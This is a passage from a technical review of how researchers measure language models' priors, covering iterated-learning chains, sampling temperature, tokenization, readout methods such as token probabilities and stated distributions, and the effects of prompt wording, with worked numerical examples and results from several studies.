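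To find where the chain settles, we need two transition probabilities. If the last answer was A, the next piece of evidence points to A 80% of the time, so the chance of answering A again is 0.8 × 0.973 + 0.2 × 0.123 = 0.803. If the last answer was B, the chance of moving to A is 0.2 × 0.973 + 0.8 × 0.123 = 0.293. In a stationary distribution, moves from A to B must balance moves from B to A, which gives

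P(A) = 0.293 / (0.293 + 0.197) = 0.598

The table repeats the calculation for other temperatures and for weaker evidence that is right only 55% of the time.

| Temperature | P(A), evidence right 80% of the time | P(A), evidence right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.551 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 0.598 | 0.689 |
| 0.25 | 0.523 | 0.813 |
| Near 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

The two columns differ because at temperatures near zero the learner always chooses the more probable hypothesis. Evidence that is right 80% of the time outweighs a 60% prior, so the learner always follows the evidence. The chain then switches hypotheses with probability 0.2 in each round, from either hypothesis, and spends half its time on each. Evidence that is right 55% of the time doesn't outweigh the prior, so the learner answers A every time. A researcher who ran chains only at temperatures near zero might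 report that this learner has no preference or that it is certain of A, depending on how informative the evidence was. The figure of 0.598 at T = 0.5 also shows that a prior that stays the same at two temperatures may still change at a third.

Griffiths and Kalish worked out the limit as temperature approaches zero, where learners choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. In their two-language example, the first language has a prior of 0.6. The chain settles at 0.6 when learners sample from the posterior, but at about 0.95 when they maximize. Any prior between 0.5 and 0.95 for the first language gives the same result under maximizing, because within that range the result depends only on the overlap between the languages and the error rate. A researcher who saw the first language in 95% of answers could infer that the learners favored it, but not by how much.

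For larger sets of hypotheses, Griffiths and Kalish connect maximizing learners to stochastic expectation–maximization, an algorithm that searches for the most probable parameters by repeatedly filling in missing data at random. By this analogy, the answers should cluster roughly around the hypotheses with the highest prior probability, and their spread should depend on how easily the evidence moves the chain from one hypothesis to another. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) showed in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* that when learners maximize, cultural transmission can magnify a weak bias shared by every learner until it looks like a near-universal rule in the resulting languages.

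Language models can give sharp answers without a low temperature. If training has already concentrated the model's probabilities on one answer, the chain behaves as if the temperature were low even at T = 1. Raising the temperature may not fix this. If training had squared the posterior probabilities and rescaled them, a temperature of 2 would restore them exactly. But researchers don't know what transformation training applied, and if the model has learned to report a mean, its answer probabilities may not reflect the spread of the posterior at any temperature. A high temperature would then add variation from alternative wordings or round numbers, which would look like a wider prior in a histogram.

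A useful experiment would therefore test all combinations of several temperatures, starting values and amounts of evidence. If the measured prior stayed the same throughout, sampling would be a reasonable explanation. If it moved toward certainty when there was little evidence and toward indifference when there was a lot, as in the example, cooling would be the likely cause.

### Later uses of Gibbs sampling with language models

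A computer draws the evidence in iterated learning, whereas the language model supplies every step in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, from June 2026. For instance, to describe a cat by its age, breed, coat and hours of sleep, the program starts with any values for these variables. It then erases one value and asks the model to fill it in given the others, listed in random order, and repeats this for another variable.

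Such a chain has exactly one stationary distribution if the model has full support, meaning that it gives every possible value a positive probability in every context. The copying model doesn't have full support, because it always answers 100 after ten heads. Its chain therefore has two states that it can never leave.

A language model that samples with softmax has full support because every token gets a nonzero probability, although settings that discard unlikely tokens can remove it. Full support makes little difference in a short chain. If a model that has seen ten heads answers 100 with probability 0.999, a different answer will take about 1,000 rounds on average, and an answer of 99 would usually lead straight back to ten heads. The chain has a unique stationary distribution in theory, but a run of 12 rounds shows only where the chain got stuck.

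In the same study, the researchers also tested sampling on distributions where the right answer is known. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to generate whole numbers from 0 to 99 with equal probability and, separately, values from a standard normal distribution. Asking for one number at a time gave distributions far from the target. Asking for a long list in one response gave overall proportions closer to the target, but the numbers in the list depended on those before them. For the base model, Gibbs sampling over sets of 16 numbers reduced both problems. For the instruction-tuned version, the bias persisted under all three methods. This fits the suspicion that instruction tuning makes a model's answers poor substitutes for random draws, although tests of one small model on two artificial distributions can't establish how large the problem is for lifespans or coins.

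One variant in the study tries to obtain random behavior from a model that answers deterministically. The program proposes a random new value and asks the model whether it would bet an amount drawn at random between $0 and $100 that the new value is more plausible than the current one. A correct bet pays $100. A model that assigns a 70% probability to the new value being more plausible should accept any stake below $70. Because the program draws the stake at random, the model will accept 70% of the time even if it always gives the same answer to the same offer.

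This is an appealing way to avoid near-deterministic answers, but it requires good numerical judgment. The instruction-tuned 8B model seemed to accept and reject bets at random, and the chain did not match the target distribution. A larger model that reasoned in writing partly solved the problem by calculating the correct acceptance rate from the target's formula. This works for a bell curve, but the model has no formula for an everyday quantity such as the length of a pharaoh's reign. It remains to be shown whether its bets on such quantities would reflect a stable belief.

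### Temperature in numbers with several tokens

The two-hypothesis example applies temperature to whole answers, whereas a language model applies it to one token at a time. These two methods are not equivalent when a number takes several tokens.

Suppose that a model writes ages digit by digit. It chooses 7 as the first digit with probability 0.6 and then any second digit with equal probability, so each age from 70 to 79 has a probability of 0.06. It chooses 8 as the first digit with probability 0.4 and always follows it with 0, so 80 has a probability of 0.4 and is by far the most likely single answer. Now lower the temperature to 0.5. If we could apply it to whole ages, the probability of 80 would become

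0.4² / (0.4² + 10 × 0.06²) = 0.82

Lowering the temperature for each token makes the probability of a first digit of 7 0.69 and that of 8 0.31, and leaves the second-digit probabilities unchanged. The probability of 80 therefore falls from 0.40 to 0.31. Near zero temperature, token-by-token sampling would never give 80, although it is the most likely age and would always be chosen if the temperature were applied to whole ages.

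The discrepancy disappears at a temperature of 1, where the token probabilities multiply to the probability of the number. At any other temperature, the effect depends on how a model divides numbers into tokens. Some models have a single token for every whole number up to 999, and others write each digit separately. Two models with identical probabilities for every age could therefore give different distributions at T = 0.5, and a researcher might mistake this effect of tokenization for a difference between the models' priors.

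When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the temperature affects every token of the reasoning as well as the final number. The model may be nearly certain to answer "70" after one line of reasoning and nearly certain to give a different number after another, so its answers can still vary across responses. Lowering the temperature then changes which lines of reasoning appear, and the resulting distribution of answers is not simply the posterior raised to a power.

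### Limits on the temperature of recent models

With some reasoning models, researchers can't choose the temperature. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, requested a temperature of 0.5 for all ten models in their experiments on how gains and losses of money would feel. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.2 accept only their default of 1.0, and the developer of Kimi K2.5 lists its temperature as fixed. The researchers used the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers and doesn't report which temperature a provider applied. Marks and Vollberg therefore warn that the effective temperature may have differed between models and contributed to the differences they found.

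For eliciting priors, a temperature fixed at 1 is less of a problem than one fixed at a low value, because the theory of iterated learning calls for sampling from the model's probabilities without rescaling them. But researchers then can't check whether a result holds at other temperatures, and a temperature of 1 doesn't guarantee that the answers will vary.

Recent models' choices can vary very little. In one of Marks and Vollberg's tasks, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 decided whether to buy a stock that would rise or fall by given percentages with equal probability. In most conditions, they picked the option with the higher expected value at least 99% of the time. Marks and Vollberg wanted to estimate loss aversion, the extra weight a decision-maker gives to losses over equal gains. When choices are this uniform, many different weights predict the same decisions, so the weight is hard to estimate.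 Marks and Vollberg interpreted the estimate only where choices varied appreciably, which in the stock task was just one condition, for one of the two models.

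## Token probabilities, repeated samples and stated distributions

At any temperature, researchers have to decide how to turn a model's outputs into a distribution. To measure a model's prior over male lifespans, for example, they can read off the probability of each possible answer, ask the question hundreds of times and count the answers, ask for a long list of lifespans in one response, or ask the model to write a percentage next to each age range. This choice, called the readout, can greatly change the measured distribution even when the model and the subject stay the same.

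### How the four readouts work

A token-probability readout uses the model's probabilities for the next token. If a question has options labeled A to D, the researcher records the probability of each letter and rescales the four values to sum to 1. The result has no sampling error. But treating these values as the model's prior assumes that the model writes each answer with the same probability it gives to the matching hypothesis, which instruction tuning doesn't guarantee.

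Repeated sampling makes the same assumption and adds sampling error. With four equally likely options, the observed frequencies in 30 answers differ from the distribution that produced them by an average total variation distance of about 0.13. With 300 answers, the average is about 0.04. It also takes about 300 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer whose probability is 1%.

Researchers can also request a long sequence in one response, such as a string of 30 letters, instead of making separate calls. This method treats each letter as an independent draw, although the model conditions each letter on all the earlier ones.

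For a stated distribution, the model writes out the percentages itself, such as "A: 40%, B: 30%, C: 20%, D: 10%", without drawing sample answers. This method assumes that the model can put its expectations into numbers and that the question is about the right expectations, since "How many people would choose A?" and "How likely is A to be true?" can have very different answers.

| Readout | Cost of one distribution | Models that allow it |
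|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | One pass through the model for single-token answers, at least one pass per option for longer ones | Open-weight models, and commercial models whose providers release the probabilities |
| Repeated sampling | Tens to thousands of calls | Any model |
| One long sequence | One call | Models that follow the format reliably |
| Stated distribution | One call | Models that follow the format reliably |

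Access to token probabilities often determines which method researchers use. When Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared readouts in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, OpenAI's interface returned token probabilities but Anthropic's did not. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* that most providers release only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) used stated distributions with models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 because access to token probabilities was limited and because those probabilities are poorly calibrated.

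### When samples match the token probabilities

Sampling at a temperature of 1 draws each token from the same probabilities that a token-probability readout records. If the answer is a single token at the start of the response, repeated sampling therefore gives only a noisier estimate of those probabilities. A large mismatch would mean that something else differed, such as the provider discarding unlikely tokens before sampling.

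First-token probabilities can differ from the frequencies found by repeated sampling when answers take more than one token. Suppose a model starts its response with "75" with probability 0.3, "80" with probability 0.2 and "About" with probability 0.5, and always follows "About" with "80". Repeated sampling gives 80 in 70% of responses. A researcher who looks only at the first token, discards "About" and renormalizes would give 80 a probability of 0.4 and wrongly report 75 as the mode.

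The remedy is to add up the probabilities of every way of writing each answer, which quickly requires a lot of computation. Huang, Diggans and colleagues asked about 300 airports, each with a three-letter code. They estimate that one distribution would take 300 to 900 passes through the model.

Written reasoning causes a different problem. If r is the reasoning and a is the answer, the probability of an answer is

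P(a) = Σ_r P(r) P(a|r)

The token probabilities at the end of a response give only P(a|r), the probability of an answer a given the reasoning r that the model happened to write. Suppose 60% of a model's lines of reasoning conclude that a man will live to 70 and 40% conclude that he will live to 80. Token probabilities from one response would then put nearly all the weight on one age, while repeated sampling would show the 60–40 split. To recover the split from token probabilities, the researcher must sample many lines of reasoning, which takes as much computation as repeated sampling. Forcing an immediate answer avoids this computation but measures the model under a different elicitation setting.

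Researchers usually discard refusals and malformed answers and rescale the rest, so the distribution describes only the cases where the model gave a valid answer. If a model refuses more often when its answer would be controversial, some controversial answers will be missing from the distribution. The two readouts that require a strict format can lose nearly all their responses. In Meister and colleagues' tests of smaller models, Llama 2 70B produced a usable stated distribution 97% of the time but a usable sequence only 3% of the time.

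### The biased-coin test

Meister and colleagues began with a task in which the prompt contains the right distribution. They told the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to simulate the flip of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The token for heads should have had probability p, but it was often far from p. The results were much closer to p when GPT-4 wrote a sequence of 30 flips or stated the percentages.

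The prompt gave the value of p, so the failure can't be due to missing knowledge. The failure shows that token probabilities can misrepresent a distribution that the model can write down correctly.

The good result for sequences may not reflect random sampling. The pattern HHTHHTHHTH has 70% heads, so a model that wrote it every time would match a 70% coin without any randomness. Meister and colleagues found that GPT-4's probability of heads changed with the position in the sequence, whereas a real coin's would stay at p. Lists of random numbers in the Gibbs-sampling experiments showed the same dependence on earlier items. A sequence may therefore be more like a stated distribution than like 30 separate draws.

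Raising the temperature of the token probabilities helped in the coin test, but one temperature can't correct every error. With two options, temperature divides the log odds, so raising it can shrink a preference for the word "heads" but can't remove it. If a model gives heads a probability of 0.99 for a 70% coin, a temperature of about 5.4 lowers it to 0.70. If the same model gives heads 0.90 for a fair coin, the same temperature lowers it only to 0.60.

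A more direct correction, which Meister and colleagues suggest, is to ask the model to state a distribution and then draw from it with an ordinary random-number generator. Verbalized rejection sampling, a method from 2025, moves only part of the randomness outside the model. A program proposes coin flips, and the model accepts or rejects each one. To turn fair flips into flips that are 70% heads, the model should accept every head and a randomly chosen three-sevenths of the tails. It can't treat all tails the same way, because rejecting them all would leave only heads and accepting them all would leave the coin fair.

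### GPT-4's distance from survey respondents

In their main experiment, Meister and colleagues compared models with people on three sets of questions. The first was 100 contentious questions from US surveys in OpinionQA, with separate results for Democrats, Republicans, men, women, and Black and white respondents. The second was 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA whose answers differ strongly between countries. The third came from 346 people, who each rated 26 books from a pool of 235 by how likely they were to read them. The researchers prompted the models to answer as a named group, either with no further help or with that group's real answers to five similar questions.

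The table gives the total variation distance from people's answers, averaged over all three datasets and both kinds of prompt. A uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability, scores 0.363.

| Readout | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 70B | Claude Opus (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.455 | 0.495 | Not available |
| Token probabilities, rescaled | 0.273 | 0.296 | 0.469 | Not available |
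| Sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.318 | 0.328 | 0.325 |
| Stated distribution | 0.229 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.226 |

Changing only the readout moves GPT-4 from much worse than a uniform guess to much better. It also reverses the ranking of the three models that have results for all four readouts. GPT-4 is the least human-like of the three by token probabilities and the most human-like by stated distributions, while GPT-3.5 Turbo goes from most to least.

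A model can score worse than a uniform guess even if it favors the majority's answer. On one US survey question, 54.8% of people said believing in God is important for being a good person and 45.2% said it is not. If a model gave "important" a probability of 0.99, its distance from the survey result would be 0.44, compared with 0.05 for an even split. Meister and colleagues report that GPT-4's token probabilities were often concentrated like this on one or two options.

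The size of the effect depends on the questions. On GlobalOpinionQA alone, GPT-4's token probabilities were no worse than a uniform guess (0.484 versus 0.486, where lower is better). Its stated distribution was still clearly better, at 0.279.

The rescaled figures need more caution because Meister and colleagues chose the temperature that brought the model closest to the human answers, which a researcher without human data could not do. The human answers determined how spread out the rescaled distribution was, and only the order of the options came from the model. Flattening GPT-4's probabilities to a uniform distribution would have closed 58% of the gap between its token probabilities and its stated distribution. Rescaling closed 86%, so the order of the options contained information about people.

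The temperature fit for Llama 3 70B seems to have gone wrong. Rescaling increased the model's distance on GlobalOpinionQA from 0.455 to 0.491. The best temperature can't increase the distance, since a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. It also shouldn't do worse than a uniform guess, since a very high temperature makes the options equally likely. Llama's rescaled figures are therefore poor evidence that rescaling couldn't improve its token probabilities.

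Meister and colleagues call the difference between the last two rows a knowledge-to-simulation gap. The sequences were further from the human distribution than the stated distributions were, by 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and up to 44% for Opus. Some of this gap comes from counting only 30 answers. If 30 answers were drawn at random from the human distribution itself, their average distance from it would be 0.115. Similarly, a model that sampled perfectly from its own stated distribution would produce answers that were, on average, further from the human distribution than the stated one was. The observed gaps are between 0.03 and 0.10, so this noise could explain a good part of them.

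### Results for models released in 2026

The advantage of stated distributions also appears in current models. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on economic games and a personality survey, and measured their agreement with people by Wasserstein distance.

They obtained a simulated distribution by prompting the model many times and pooling the answers, and a stated one by asking it a single question about the whole population. They report stated distributions for 17 of the models, on nine tasks.

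The first move in a game gives the cleanest comparison, since the model sees only the rules. The distances below are averages over nine game roles, with every choice rescaled to 0–100. Fresh samples of the human data would be at a distance of about 2.

| Model | Simulated | Stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.85 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.9 | 9.40 |
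| Socrates-Qwen-14B-DPO | 20.0 | 10.22 |
| OSim-8B | 21.9 | 11.89 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.31 |

All 13 general-purpose models with both results came closer to people on this task when they stated the distribution. One reason may be that some models gave the same answer every time when sampled repeatedly. In Push/Pull, a two-option version of the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 5 was at a distance of 57.0 from people and GPT-5.6 Sol at 43.0. Those figures fit a human split of 57 to 43, with Opus always choosing the less popular option and Sol always choosing the more popular one. An even split would have been at a distance of 7. In the dictator game, where a player decides how much money to share, nine general-purpose models all had a distance of 25.8, as they would if they all gave the same answer every time.

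The other eight tasks add information about individuals, which makes the simulated answers more varied. In one task, the model sees 49 of a person's 50 survey answers and predicts the remaining one. The simulated distribution was closer to people's answers on this task for 12 of the 13 general-purpose models. Over all nine tasks, the stated distribution was closer in 85 of 117 comparisons. The stated distribution is therefore the better measure for most current models when the prompt is the same every time, but its advantage shrinks when each prompt describes a different person.

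Huang, Xie and colleagues report that models trained on behavioral data tend to show the opposite pattern. Centaur-70B, which was fine-tuned on psychology experiments, shows it most strongly. It ranked second of 20 on simulated distributions but last of 17 on stated ones, and its simulated distributions were closer than its stated ones to human distributions on all nine tasks. For the other three behavioral models with both results, the simulated distribution was closer in 13 comparisons and the stated one in 14, so the reversal comes mainly from Centaur. Training on single choices may have taught Centaur to vary its answers as people do while damaging its ability to write a sensible table of percentages. It also answered only 38% of multiple-choice economics problems correctly, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B.

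Rankings of the 17 models by the two readouts correlated at 0.51, so models that did well on one tended to do well on the other, with many exceptions. BehaviorBench did not include token probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the newest models' token probabilities are as far from people as GPT-4's were.

### Single choices and stated distributions for air travel

In the BehaviorBench games, readouts could differ partly because some come from a request for a move and others from a question about a population. Huang, Diggans and colleagues found a similar contrast without human data. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a list of 300 US airports and asked where a traveler from Indianapolis would fly.

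| Readout | Temperature | Different destinations | Share of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 single choices | 0.2 | 1 | 100% |
| Stated distributions | 0.2 | 35 | 58% |
| 300 single choices | 1.0 | 2 | 100% |
| Stated distributions | 1.0 | 34 | 46% |

At a temperature of 1, the model chose Chicago O'Hare 97% of the time and Chicago Midway the rest. In 300 calls, any other airport with a probability of at least 1% would probably have appeared. The study reports 35 destinations in a single stated distribution, but that figure probably combines 20 responses. Elsewhere in the study, a single response for Indianapolis contained 19 destinations, and 20 responses together contained 32. Either way, the stated distributions included far more destinations than the one or two that appeared in repeated samples.

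Temperature has much less effect on a stated distribution because the model writes the spread into its answer. At zero temperature, the stated distribution still covered 27 destinations.

Near-constant answers are compatible with a broad stated distribution if the model treats the question as a request for its best guess. When Llama 3.3 70B stated a distribution, it typically gave its top destination a probability of about 17%. Someone who believed those numbers and had to name one destination would be right most often by always naming the top one, and less often by drawing at random from the distribution. The coin chains had the same ambiguity between a best guess and a random draw.

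### The dispute over which readout is the model's prior

Hu and Levy (2023) argued for using token probabilities in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They compared direct measurement with prompting on word prediction, sentence plausibility and syntax. According to Meister and colleagues, direct measurement generally did as well as prompting or better.

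Those tasks suit token probabilities, because a model's probability for a word is its prediction of that word. Hu and Levy's results are a good reason not to treat a model's stated percentages as a report of its token probabilities, and the two also diverge sharply for the biased coin and the airports. But these results don't show that token probabilities are the model's prior over lifespans, because a model answering a question about lifespans may be imitating people's best guesses.

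Critics of token probabilities reply that instruction tuning makes them too concentrated on a few answers. For GPT-4, the evidence is strong in the coin test, where the prompt specified how spread out the answers should be. In the surveys, the criticism depends on what the distribution is supposed to describe. Most of the spread in a survey comes from disagreement between people. A model asked for its own opinion can give the same answer every time without being miscalibrated, just as a person can. In Meister and colleagues' experiment, a constant answer is an error because the prompts ask for the answers of a whole group.

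The criticism is stronger for lifespans. Even a single well-informed respondent should be uncertain when a particular man will die, and a nearly constant answer hides that uncertainty. It is harder to establish whether the uncertainty is missing from the model or only from its answers. Stated distributions suggest it is missing only from the answers, if they express the model's own expectations.

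That condition is the main objection to stated distributions. Meister and colleagues treat them as a model's knowledge about people's opinions, while Huang, Diggans and colleagues treat them as the model's own beliefs about what will happen. For surveys, the first reading is more convincing. Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to estimate how various groups would answer. On the same two datasets, the workers' estimates were on average 0.250 away from the truth, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated distributions. GPT-4 isn't reporting its own opinions when it states a distribution for Republicans, just as a Democrat isn't when estimating how Republicans answer.

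When the prompt named no group, GPT-4's sequences were slightly closer to people than its stated distributions, with distances of about 0.39 against 0.40 on OpinionQA and 0.22 against 0.23 on the book ratings. So GPT-4's stated distributions had an advantage only when the prompt asked about a particular group, but Llama 3 70B still did better with stated distributions when no group was named. For both models, token probabilities remained the furthest from people on OpinionQA.

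The airport study offers some evidence that stated distributions do more than repeat well-known facts about travel. When Huang, Diggans and colleagues gave the same prompts to Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, the two had the same top destination for only 30% of traveler descriptions. If both models had only repeated well-known facts, they should have largely agreed, so at least one was expressing something other than accurate knowledge. Each distribution was fairly stable when the same model answered again, but a stable answer can still be a poor guide to what the model expects in another context.

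When a question concerns a fact about the world, a model's knowledge is hard to separate from its expectations. A model that has learned how long men live should expect a new man's lifespan to follow roughly that distribution. It can also be unclear whether a question asks for the model's own expectations or its predictions of people's guesses. The reigns of pharaohs would make a good test because people overestimate them, so a model could give one distribution for actual reigns and another for people's guesses. If it did, only the first could be the model's own prior, and it would not have to match people's answers as the second would. A researcher who asked the model how people would respond and then reported that it had a human-like prior would have confused the two distributions.

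### What carries over to cognitive tasks

Results from opinion surveys and choices of destination apply to the priors in cognitive tasks only by analogy. In these results, changing the readout can alter a model's apparent agreement with people by more than the gap between two models, but we can't tell from them how large the effect would be for lifespans, film earnings or the strength of causes. A survey distribution also combines different people's opinions, whereas a chain in iterated learning is meant to reveal one learner's uncertainty.

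Zhu and Griffiths and Cui and Yu all used single sampled answers and didn't compare readouts. In the games, that method gave results far from people's for most general-purpose models. If the same happens with everyday quantities, a stated distribution might show more variation than the 100 answers from GPT-4, and the low variability that Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge would be partly an effect of the readout. Cheng and colleagues used token probabilities in their cipher experiment, so their results can't be compared directly with either study.

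A modified chain could test this. In each round, the model would state a distribution over lifespans given the man's current age, and the program would draw the next lifespan from it. The draws would then be random even if the model gave the same response every time. If the stated distributions followed Bayes' rule with the experimenter's likelihood, the chain would settle on the prior they imply. The experimenter could also ask for the distribution of lifespans before giving any age. If that distribution differed greatly from the one the chain settled on, the model's stated beliefs would be inconsistent with each other, and no choice between readouts would recover a single prior.

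## Wording and cover stories

Every readout requires putting the problem into words, and most researchers try only one wording. A paraphrase keeps the problem the same, so the prior should also stay the same, and any shift larger than sampling noise is measurement error. A new cover story changes the subject, for example from a protein to a medicine. A shift can then be correct, because the respondent may expect different things of medicines and proteins.

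### The same counts in two stories

A prompt might describe a gene that turns on in 30% of DNA fragments without help, and in 10 of 16 fragments exposed to a protein. A paraphrase might read "the gene was active in 10 of the 16 fragments that had contact with the protein". A different cover story could use the same numbers for molecules that emit photons 30% of the time without help, and in 10 of 16 cases while a psychic uses his power.

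To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the cause either does nothing or produces the effect in 70% of the cases where the background fails to. If it works, the effect occurs with probability 0.79 under the noisy-OR rule. Ten successes and six failures are then

(0.79 / 0.30)¹⁰ × (0.21 / 0.70)⁶ ≈ 11.7

times more probable if the cause works than if it does nothing. A respondent who gave the protein an even chance of working is now 92% sure that it works, and expects it to turn on about 64 of 100 fragments that are currently off. A respondent who gave the psychic one chance in 1,000 is now about 1% sure, and expects roughly one molecule in 100 to respond. The whole gap comes from the prior, and anyone who answered both questions the same way would probably be ignoring what they know about psychics.

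People's expectations change with the subject. The students in Griffiths and Tenenbaum's study predicted lifespans and film earnings as if their priors for the two had quite different shapes. Expectations about causes may vary less. Yeung and Griffiths estimated people's priors for several causal systems and stressed the "key similarities" between those priors.

The number of letters changed is a poor guide to whether the problem has changed. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies to change their meaning. People and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rated both versions, using negative numbers for immoral acts.

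| Change in the scenario | People's mean rating | GPT-4o-mini's mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing the elevator on an elderly neighbor → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself → food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Breaking a wounded combatant's hand → taking it | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

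GPT-4o-mini's ratings reflected the change in the last scenario but barely moved in the other three. These are moral ratings from one old model, so they don't measure a prior, but they show a weakness in paraphrase tests. A model that misses the difference between "shame" and "shave" would also look stable under harmless rewording. A useful test should therefore include both paraphrases and changes of meaning, and check that only the changes of meaning affect the answer.

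### GPT-4's priors under four other cover stories

In their preprint, Zhu and Griffiths repeated the causal experiment with four other stories for which human priors were available. They kept the starting values and the noisy-OR rule. They tested only causes that make the effect more likely, because the human data for these stories include only such causes.

| Story | Cause | Effect | What the prompt says about the cause beforehand |
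|---|---|---|---|
| Genes (original) | A protein | A gene turns on | It may or may not have an influence |
| Pencils | A carbon structure called super lead | A detector signals it | The company is building the machines to detect it |
| Medicine | An allergy medicine | A hormonal imbalance | The new medicines cause abnormal hormone levels |
| Dogs | A kind of music | Dogs wag their tails | Some dogs wag their tails after some kinds of music |
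| Psychics | A psychic's power | Molecules emit photons | Psychics claim that they can do this |

Zhu and Griffiths concluded that GPT-4's priors aligned with the human ones in these stories too. They again judged this by eye and reported no statistic for the comparison.

The experiment varies the content of the problem, so it can show that the agreement isn't limited to genes and proteins. Each story had only one wording, however, so the experiment can't show that the measured prior would stay the same if the story were paraphrased. It is also a weak test of whether GPT-4 uses the content. If people's priors are similar across the stories, a model whose prior favors strong causes in every story could match all of them without using the information that the cause is a medicine or a psychic. Stories that elicit clearly different priors from people would be a better test.

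Each story also assigns GPT-4 a different job. The gene story leaves open whether the cause works, but some of the others state outright that it does, so a "prior" measured after them already includes that information. In the gene story, GPT-4 answered two separate questions with one number each. In the others, it answered both at once as a pair, and the format example, "(50, 50)", might pull answers toward the middle.

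GPT-4 estimates a different quantity in the pencil story than in the other four. In those, it predicts what the cause will do to 100 cases where the effect is absent, which measures the cause's strength, w₁. In the pencil story, it predicts how many of 100 pencils containing super lead will set off the detector. This number includes pencils that would have set it off anyway, so the correct proportion is 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁). Zhu and Griffiths don't mention converting GPT-4's answer to w₁ before they generate the next round's evidence.

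If the experimenters used the answer directly as w₁, the estimates would rise even for a respondent who only repeats the proportion in the evidence. With w₀ fixed at 0.3, w₁ starting at 0.7 and no sampling noise, the answers would be 79, 85, 90 and 93, and would pass 99 by the tenth round. The result would look like a strong belief in super lead detectors. If the experimenters asked people the same question and used their answers the same way, the human estimates would rise too, and the human and model priors would agree because of a flaw in the question.

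Separating the effect of wording from the effect of content would require several paraphrases of each story. If the pencil and psychic priors differed by 20 points on average, while paraphrases of the same story differed by only 5, the difference could credibly be attributed to content. If paraphrasing alone moved the prior by 20 points, a similar gap between single wordings of the two stories would be little evidence that content mattered.

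### Wording that changes trust in the evidence

Wording can also change an answer without touching the prior. For a hypothesis h and evidence d, Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

posterior odds = prior odds × p(d|h) / p(d|not h)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which depends on how far the respondent trusts the evidence. Suppose a fact has probability 0.8 if h is true and 0.2 if h is false, a likelihood ratio of 4. Learning this fact moves a respondent with a prior of 50% to 80%. But suppose the respondent hears it from someone who tells the truth half the time and otherwise makes things up, asserting the fact with probability 0.5 whether or not it is true. The probability of hearing the assertion is then 0.65 if h is true and 0.35 if h is false, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1.86 and the respondent moves only to 65%.

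A researcher who saw the answer of 65% and assumed a likelihood ratio of 4 would infer a prior of 32%. The researcher could not detect the mistake from that answer alone, because a prior of 50% with weak evidence and a prior of 32% with strong evidence can both produce 65%. Telling them apart requires at least one more answer, such as the respondent's probability of h before receiving any evidence.

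In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models for the probability that a statement was true of a scene described in an image caption. Each model answered from the caption alone and then, in a separate call, with an extra sentence that made the statement either more or less likely. For example, if people are holding umbrellas on wet ground, it has probably rained, but learning of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The prompt introduced the extra sentence either as "something else you learned" or with "Someone said that".

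Jhang measured how far the answers moved in the right direction, averaged over the two sentences:

s = ½[(p₊ − p₀) + (p₀ − p₋)] = ½(p₊ − p₋)

Here p₀ is the answer from the caption alone, and p₊ and p₋ are the answers after the strengthening and weakening sentences. The prior answer p₀ cancels out and was also the same for both wordings, so any difference between the wordings must come from how the model responds to the added sentence.

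The formal tests covered 15 configurations, each a model and a way of running it, with 240 captions for two local models and 120 for the rest. When models "learned" the sentence, s ranged from 16.1 to 28.9 points. "Someone said that" reduced s by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 configurations. The tests did not establish a reduction for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, where s fell by 0.9 points, or for Qwen3.5-4B, where it rose by 0.6. The average probability changes for seven configurations show where the reduction came from.

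| Model | Weakening: learned | Weakening: reported | Strengthening: learned | Strengthening: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −21.3 | −18.3 | +15.9 | +15.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −25.6 | −25.7 | +14.4 | +4.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −24.7 | −16.5 | +25.9 | +23.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −17.3 | −17.2 | +17.8 | +16.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −18.6 | −13.9 | +25.4 | +24.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −26.4 | −19.6 | +26.9 | +25.5 |
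| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −28.7 | −23.5 | +27.9 | +24.9 |

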